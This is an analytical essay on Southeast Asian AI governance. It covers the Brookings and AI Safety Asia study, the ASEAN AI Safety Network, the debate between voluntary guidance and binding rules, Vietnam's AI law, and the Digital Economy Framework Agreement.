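
### The Brookings and AI Safety Asia study

Chua and Tham work for AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, and Okolo for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Their August 2025 study draws on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025, with 29 panellists and more than 1,000 participants. They used the discussions and official documents to write profiles of eleven countries, which the panellists then reviewed.

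The method gives local experts a real say, but it has limits. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, while the other eight countries shared three. At least five of the panellists were advisers to AI Safety Asia. The authors also acknowledge that civil society speakers said little about their own sector's work, perhaps because officials on the panels drew the conversation towards government policy.

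Six countries had national AI strategies, while Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not yet published one. Only Singapore and Thailand had frameworks for generative AI. Chua and colleagues call frontier AI a "blind spot" for the region and point out that the Roadmap neglects catastrophic risk. They also write that ASEAN had not yet considered agentic AI, meaning systems that can act without constant human direction. This is slightly overstated, because the Expanded Guide mentions such systems in its passage on misalignment. It would be fairer to say that ASEAN noticed the problem but recommended very little.

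The study also treats catastrophic risk as less urgent than its criticism might suggest. It ranks tasks by urgency and importance, and rates preparing for frontier AI high on both but planning for catastrophic risk only moderately urgent. It notes that a UN expert panel considered such risks very urgent for the world, but says that Southeast Asian governments must build basic capacity first. The distinction is hard to maintain, since the catastrophes the study describes would mostly come from frontier systems, and a government could hardly prepare for frontier AI without thinking about catastrophic risk.

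When AI Safety Asia asked participants how governments should divide resources between existential risks and societal risks such as job losses and disinformation, close to 70% also favoured the societal risks. The participants did not represent the general public, but people who attend events on AI safety are probably more worried about catastrophe than most, which makes the result more striking.

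The study's most ambitious proposal is a Southeast Asia Frontier AI and Emergency Risk Special Taskforce, or SAFER. The name uses "emergency" instead of "catastrophic" to fit the acronym. The taskforce would identify the risks that matter most to the region, run crisis-planning exercises for officials, monitor progress towards more autonomous AI, and help members agree on positions for international talks. It could be part of the Working Group or report to senior officials or ministers, and Japanese and EU programmes could fund it. Laos or Timor-Leste could then follow the subject without employing a team of specialists.

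The roundtables did not directly discuss the study's recommendations, so the panellists' participation is not evidence that they or their governments want such a taskforce. The study also suggests that the taskforce could close or merge into the Working Group after a review period unless members renew it by consensus. That would guard against keeping a useless committee, but any one government could then end the taskforce by opposing renewal, even if it was working well. Elsewhere the study suggests getting around the consensus rule with "ASEAN Minus X", which lets willing members go ahead without the rest. ASEAN uses it for economic agreements and would have to extend it to AI safety.

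The taskforce would also need experts, who are expensive. The study puts the funding of Singapore's AI safety institute at $37 million and the UK's planned spending on AI safety research at £100 million up to 2030. It proposes that Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines lead the research and share the results. This is sensible for the poorer members, although it would probably deepen a reliance on Singapore already evident in the Guide.

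### The AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders chose a different plan, which Malaysia had promoted as chair. At their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, they adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. CADE says it will support the senior officials and the Working Group by pooling expertise, guiding policy and spreading good practice. It therefore gives the Working Group another source of advice without replacing it. Because the network is voluntary, it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model for testing.

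Malaysia counted the network among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). The declaration's opening lines also mention AI's "significant potential" before its risks (ASEAN, 2025). Chua and colleagues had worried that this habit of placing AI safety inside larger economic and digital programmes could leave it with too little attention. However, the economic label may have helped Malaysia get a safety proposal in front of ten heads of government.

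The network has been slow to start. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the initial rollout was expected in early 2026. The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia's digital minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Yet in July the secretary-general was still promising to establish the network formally "within this year", according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). It is unclear whether the Kuala Lumpur office was working by early December.

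ASEAN has meanwhile been working on AI for small businesses. In the same speech, the secretary-general described a planned leaders' declaration, under the Philippines' chairmanship, on helping these businesses grow with AI. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports similar priorities for Singapore's chairmanship in 2027. Chua and colleagues had hoped that Singapore would use that chairmanship for a regional declaration on AI governance.

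In September 2026, Singapore took a more ambitious safety proposal to the United Nations. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The UN is a sensible venue because the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are members of it but not of ASEAN.

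### Fraud first, or frontier risk?

Phar and Li (2026) argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage the superpowers' crises but would not save Southeast Asia from the "collateral damage of frontier tech". They are right that such a hotline would do little for other countries. If an AI-assisted attack disabled a hospital in Manila, neither superpower would necessarily treat it as a reason to call the other. ASEAN could not stop an American or Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, but it could give its members early warning, a shared account of the attack, and help for those with few experts.

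Others argue that governments with little money should first tackle fraud, deepfakes and the shortage of skills, and leave frontier safety to the countries where the developers are. Southeast Asia builds few frontier models, and the models it does build are modest. Vietnam's PhoGPT, one of the Expanded Guide's model cases, has 3.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ASEAN notes that its makers did not mean it to compete with the leading commercial systems. Thailand is spending about $3 million on a national language model.

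In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that it matters to the region whether AI is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible, not simply which great power builds the most capable model. The essay is about access, so it supports the view above only indirectly. It also notes the region's dependence on foreign suppliers, which is one reason to care about the safety of their products.

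The case for starting with fraud is persuasive as advice on spending, because Myanmar and Timor-Leste lack comprehensive data protection laws and a plan for runaway AI would do little for them until they have such laws. It is much less persuasive as a reason to ignore frontier models. Chua and colleagues cite an estimate that 78% of Southeast Asians use the internet, and attackers can target them with a model built anywhere. Indonesia's national data centre suffered a ransomware attack in 2024. The study cites the attack as an example of poor cybersecurity and does not attribute it to AI, but more capable models would make such weaknesses easier to exploit.

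The two sets of problems also overlap. ASEAN's Expanded Guide lists larger and more sophisticated scams among the frontier risks. Secure networks, trained investigators and prompt incident reports would help against both a gang that clones voices and an attacker with the latest model, so a poor government can begin by tackling fraud and still be preparing for more serious threats.

But fraud prevention will not reveal whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would evade human control. Finding out takes specialists and usually the developer's cooperation, which a small country has little power to demand. Together, ASEAN's members have more bargaining power. The region has over 700 million people, and Johor, in Malaysia, may become one of Asia's largest data centre hubs. Governments could ask developers for safety test results before buying their models for public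 services, or ask data centre operators to report serious incidents, but the Expanded Guide includes neither idea.

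## From voluntary guidance to binding rules: the dispute up to December 2026

Since 2025, critics have argued less about gaps in the two guides and more about whether ASEAN should keep writing voluntary texts. Supporters of voluntary guidance point to the region's politics and to interoperability, which means that countries' rules are similar enough for a firm complying in one to operate in another without starting again. Supporters of binding rules answer that harm from AI crosses borders and that companies can ignore a guide. Some writers want voluntary guidance now and binding rules later.

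### The case for soft law

Trajano (2025) points out in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* that ASEAN's lack of a parliament makes binding rules harder to put in place. Trajano is a research fellow at RSIS and wrote the brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank. The lack of a parliament helps explain why ASEAN chose a guide, but it is not evidence that the guide works. ASEAN concludes treaties when its members want them enough, as it did on digital trade in November 2026.

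Members' unequal capacities also count against a common rule. Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos could not have met a single strict standard, and a standard they could meet would have required almost nothing of Singapore. A voluntary text lets each government do what it can manage, but it puts no pressure on a government with few laws and few specialists to move quickly.

The speed of AI development is another reason for caution about binding rules. Trajano notes that the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, published in 2021, does not mention AI in its 140 pages. A treaty drafted that year might also have missed generative AI, and amending it would have meant another round of negotiation. Ministers can supplement a guide much more easily. But ASEAN has made little use of this advantage, taking almost a year to add generative AI to the Guide and putting off frontier AI.

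Huang and Lee make the economic argument on the website LawTech.Asia. They argue that the two guides already give ASEAN governments a sound basis for national rules, so there is no need to imitate the EU, China or the United States. If Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines all built their rules on the same principles and risk-assessment method, a Malaysian company selling software that screens job applicants could test for bias once and show the results in all three countries. Otherwise it might pay for three tests. The difference would matter most to small firms. An article for the Lowy Institute puts micro, small and medium-sized firms at about 97% of ASEAN's businesses and nearly 45% of its GDP.

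Eunice Huang is head of AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific, though the article gives the authors' personal views. Google would benefit from light and uniform rules, and it was one of the companies that received the 2023 draft. The article therefore needs careful reading, but its point about small firms is sound. Its argument is weaker because firms lose little when voluntary guides differ, since nobody has to follow them, and much more when laws differ. The ASEAN texts can prevent differences between laws only if legislators borrow from them. Huang and Lee themselves tell governments to adapt the guides to national conditions and pick useful ideas from abroad, which leaves plenty of room for the laws to diverge.

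The best evidence for ASEAN's use of soft law comes from outside AI. Isono (2026), in *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義* ("The Significance of DEFA"), a brief for Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, argues that counting only binding commitments leads people to misjudge how ASEAN integrates. After ASEAN wrote model contract clauses for sending data abroad, Singapore issued guidance based on them and business practice changed. While ASEAN was building a shared electronic customs system, members without a national system created one. Thailand and Singapore linked their QR-code payments, and ASEAN then encouraged other members to do the same.

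In all of these cases, the participants gained something, such as faster customs clearance or easier payments. Much of AI governance mainly benefits others. For example, a bank that tests its loan software for bias pays for the test, but most of the benefit goes to applicants it would have wrongly refused, so fewer banks will volunteer. Isono also cites the EU's AI Pact, in which companies made voluntary commitments before the AI Act applied to them. But they knew the law was coming, so the example is better support for soft law as a first step than for soft law alone.

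### The case for binding rules

Trajano reaches much the same conclusion. Citing malicious uses such as election deepfakes, she argues that ASEAN should review its guidelines, identify which members are technologically ready for enforceable rules, and begin with them. She wants Singapore to go first because it already enforces a Cybersecurity Act and its neighbours could align their rules with a Singaporean AI law. A month earlier, Trajano and Benjamin Ang had argued in *Soft but Ethical*, a paper listed by RSIS, that soft law had helped with flexibility and interoperability but that ASEAN also needed binding safeguards. However, Trajano does not define the baseline of technological and governance capacity that would make a country ready, so a reluctant government could claim for years that it falls short.

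In January 2026, Kyle Dane Ballogan's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, in Modern Diplomacy, urged the Philippines to use its year as ASEAN chair to campaign for a binding agreement broader than the treaty on high-risk AI that Ngo had proposed in 2024. Ballogan argues that disinformation and cyberattacks cross borders too easily for eleven separate policies, and that members would have more leverage together. The agreement would borrow from the EU's AI Act, including its risk categories, sanctions, technical assistance and phased deadlines. Phasing is a good answer to part of the capacity problem, because Laos could have more time and help than Singapore.

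The timetable was much less realistic. Ballogan writes that the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in 2021, but the European Commission proposed it that year and Parliament approved it in 2024. The EU needed three years even with a legislature, so ASEAN, which has none, was not going to finish in one, although Ballogan suggests that Singapore could complete the work in 2027.

Ballogan's precedent is ASEAN's 2002 treaty on haze, the smoke from forest and peat fires that drifts across the region. The treaty shows that ASEAN can make binding rules about a cross-border harm, but also that signing a treaty may achieve little. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014, and severe haze returned the next year.

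The Lowy Institute article takes a middle position. It describes three possible futures:

- **Consolidation:** ASEAN's voluntary principles mature into common norms.
- **Fragmentation:** members align separately with the EU, the United States or China.
- **Hybridisation:** ASEAN's framework mixes with outside approaches.

According to the article, the voluntary approach could "slip into insignificance" without follow-through. The article's main remedy is a regional review mechanism to check that members apply the principles consistently. Other recommendations are national AI offices, funding for weaker members and compatibility with international standards.

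A review is the most practical of these ideas because it needs no treaty and little money. The article doesn't specify who would conduct it or whether its results would be public. Publishing them would be as sensitive as publishing the progress tracking that Fong wanted from the Working Group, so ASEAN could start with simple facts, such as whether each member has a data protection law in force.

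### Vietnam legislates first

Trajano wrote in September 2025 that no member state had enacted a dedicated, binding AI law. Vietnam enacted one three months later. According to Fong's February 2026 review for Fulcrum, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, the law takes effect in phases over four years, starting in March 2026. Vietnam passed it together with updated laws on intellectual property and cybersecurity, which also cover AI incidents. It planned to set up the regulatory authorities during 2026 and settle enforcement details along the way.

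Vietnam adapted the EU's idea of sorting AI systems by risk. Its law has fewer categories, and they apply only to lawful systems, so none matches the EU's "unacceptable risk". The EU sorts systems mainly by how people use them, while Vietnam sorts them by their impact. Vietnam also drew on South Korea and Japan, which put more emphasis on innovation.

Vietnam's law fits poorly with Trajano's plan for the most capable country to go first and the rest to follow. Vietnam ranked well below Singapore in the 2021 governance data that Fong used in 2024, yet it legislated first. Readiness to legislate evidently depends on politics as well as capacity. But enforcing a law takes more capacity than passing one, and it is too early to know how well Vietnam will enforce its law.

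The law also changes the argument about interoperability. A Malaysian company that sells AI in Vietnam now has to follow Vietnam's categories, even if it has carefully completed the Guide's risk template. Thailand may add another set. Its officials began drafting a law on the EU's model, then spent two years adapting it to local conditions. The draft would let each sector's authorities decide which uses are high-risk. When Fong wrote, Thailand had no clear date for passing it, and Indonesia expected to issue a presidential regulation in early 2026. ASEAN has the best chance of keeping such rules compatible before they become law, and for Vietnam that chance has largely passed.

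### Who actually used the Guide?

Similar principles are poor evidence that a country copied ASEAN's. Fong traces most of the principles in the region to the same few international texts, including those of UNESCO, the EU, NIST and the OECD. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* shows that the Guide also refers to the UNESCO and EU texts. A government that promises "fairness" or "transparency" could have taken the word from any of these texts. The dates and the sources that governments acknowledge are better evidence of copying.

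| Member | Policy | Main sources or focus | Influence of the Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Voluntary guide, 2025 | The Guide | Clear |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines, 2024 | OECD, UNESCO and the Guide | Likely, but partial |
| Vietnam | AI law, 2025 | EU, South Korea and Japan | No clear sign |
| Thailand | Draft AI law | EU | No clear sign |
| Indonesia | Circular on AI ethics, 2023 | National concerns | None; the circular came first |
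| Singapore | Model framework, 2019 and 2020 | EU and OECD expert groups | None; the Guide borrowed from it |

Brunei is the only clear case of the Guide's influence, because it cited the Guide as a key source for its own guidelines. But it could have found similar principles in the UNESCO or OECD texts, so the Guide may have saved Brunei work without changing the result. Malaysia cites ASEAN among several sources, so it might well have written much the same guidelines without the Guide.

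Trajano also reports that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos closely follow the Guide in regional work. None of the three had finished a national AI strategy when she wrote, so it is hard to see what difference the Guide had made within these countries.

### Shared principles, unequal enforcement

Fong finds that members broadly agree on principles but differ widely in their ability to enforce rules. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not implemented personal data protection laws by early 2026. Laos had a law on electronic data, and Brunei adopted a data protection order in 2025. In Timor-Leste, an estimated 34% of people used the internet in 2023, so basic digital development is more urgent there than AI rules.

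The lack of data protection laws in some countries also limits who could enforce an AI law. European data protection officials want the authorities that already police privacy to supervise AI as well, because they know how to investigate the misuse of data. Fong thinks this could work in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand if their authorities learned to monitor whole AI systems and coordinated with competition and consumer protection regulators. A country without a functioning data protection authority could not take this route. Even if ASEAN adopted a binding AI rule, someone harmed by AI in Timor-Leste might have no authority to complain to.

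Hybridisation fits these facts best of the Lowy Institute's three futures. Brunei's borrowing is a small sign of consolidation, and Vietnam's law mixes foreign regulatory models with its own choices. Members have not simply joined rival camps. Fong writes that China's AI governance principles have gained little traction in the region, although Chinese AI models are cheap and easy to customise, and Malaysia uses one from DeepSeek in its national AI system.

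Outside powers can still put pressure on ASEAN members in ways that ASEAN cannot. Under a trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025, American tariffs could return to 24% if Malaysia forms preferential economic ties with a country that threatens essential US interests. ASEAN has no comparable penalty for a member that ignores the Guide.

### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

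ASEAN's members agreed on binding digital rules in 2026, though mainly about trade. They signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November, after negotiating from September 2023 to May 2026. According to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), it is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. It covers digital trade, payments, data flows, cybersecurity and AI.

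Although DEFA is a binding treaty, its AI provisions appear to require very little. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) places AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aims to help regulators work together as technology changes. When the talks ended, ASEAN (2026) listed AI among the areas covered. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* also describes the AI provisions as cooperation.

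JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026) is more explicit. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, found that the provisions on emerging technologies "lack binding obligations" and predicted that cooperation on AI would focus on building capacity. It advised Japanese technology companies to treat the provisions as political commitments. The report dates from November 2025, before lawyers had finished checking the text, so the final wording may be stronger, although nothing in the official summaries suggests that it is.

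It is unclear whether one member could bring a formal dispute against another over the AI provisions. If those provisions only commit members to cooperate, there would be little to dispute. Thailand, for example, might complain that a neighbour had refused to share information, but it could hardly complain that the neighbour had let companies sell an unsafe AI system.

JETRO expected DEFA to protect companies from being forced to disclose source code, with an exception for national security. This clause may have the most practical effect on AI of any in the agreement. It could make it harder for regulators to inspect a suspicious AI system, depending on how broadly governments interpret the exception.

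DEFA could still help with interoperability. Fong hoped that its chapter on emerging issues would bring members' standards closer together and limit fragmentation. The size of the gain is very uncertain. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, reports hopes that DEFA will help lift the region's digital economy to as much as $2 trillion by 2030, about twice what current trends would produce. But Google, Temasek and Bain, in a report cited by Cepeda, put the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and expect it to pass $1 trillion only by 2035. The two forecasts may count different things, and neither isolates the effect of common AI rules.

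The treaty also lets members start a project when they are ready and allows the others to join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. The provision is a sensible way around the consensus rule, but it may leave the least prepared countries further behind.

DEFA is due to take effect 180 days after signature, in mid-May 2027. JETRO had expected it to start later, in late 2027 or 2028, because some governments must first approve it domestically. The Philippines is one of them. Its trade department told BusinessWorld before the signing that the country would have to ratify the agreement.

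### What Manila delivered and what Singapore plans

The Philippines had raised expectations of more. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then Speaker of its House of Representatives, said the country would present ASEAN with a regulatory framework for AI in 2026, based on a draft Philippine law. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. later promised to promote responsible AI in all three areas of ASEAN's work: security, the economy, and society and culture.

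DEFA was the main digital result. At the November summit, Marcos said the Philippines would complete all 19 of its priority economic projects by the end of the year, including the signing of DEFA (Nuval, 2026, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*). Press accounts of the summit also mention progress on a trade deal with Canada and talks on financing infrastructure. They do not mention Romualdez's framework or a separate AI treaty, so the binding agreement Ballogan wanted seems not to have made much progress.

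Singapore takes over in 2027 with two broad economic priorities, which Gan described as deeper integration within ASEAN and more cooperation with outside partners. The first DEFA projects could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. These plans do not include the binding AI rules that Trajano and Ballogan hoped Singapore would champion. Singapore had no comprehensive AI law when Trajano wrote, and it would struggle to persuade its neighbours to accept obligations it had not accepted itself.

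DEFA may offer Singapore a more modest option. Singapore already has a toolkit for testing AI systems, AI Verify, and could invite Malaysia and Thailand to agree to recognise one another's test results, with other members joining when they are able. Companies would then have a commercial reason to take the tests, even where no law required them.
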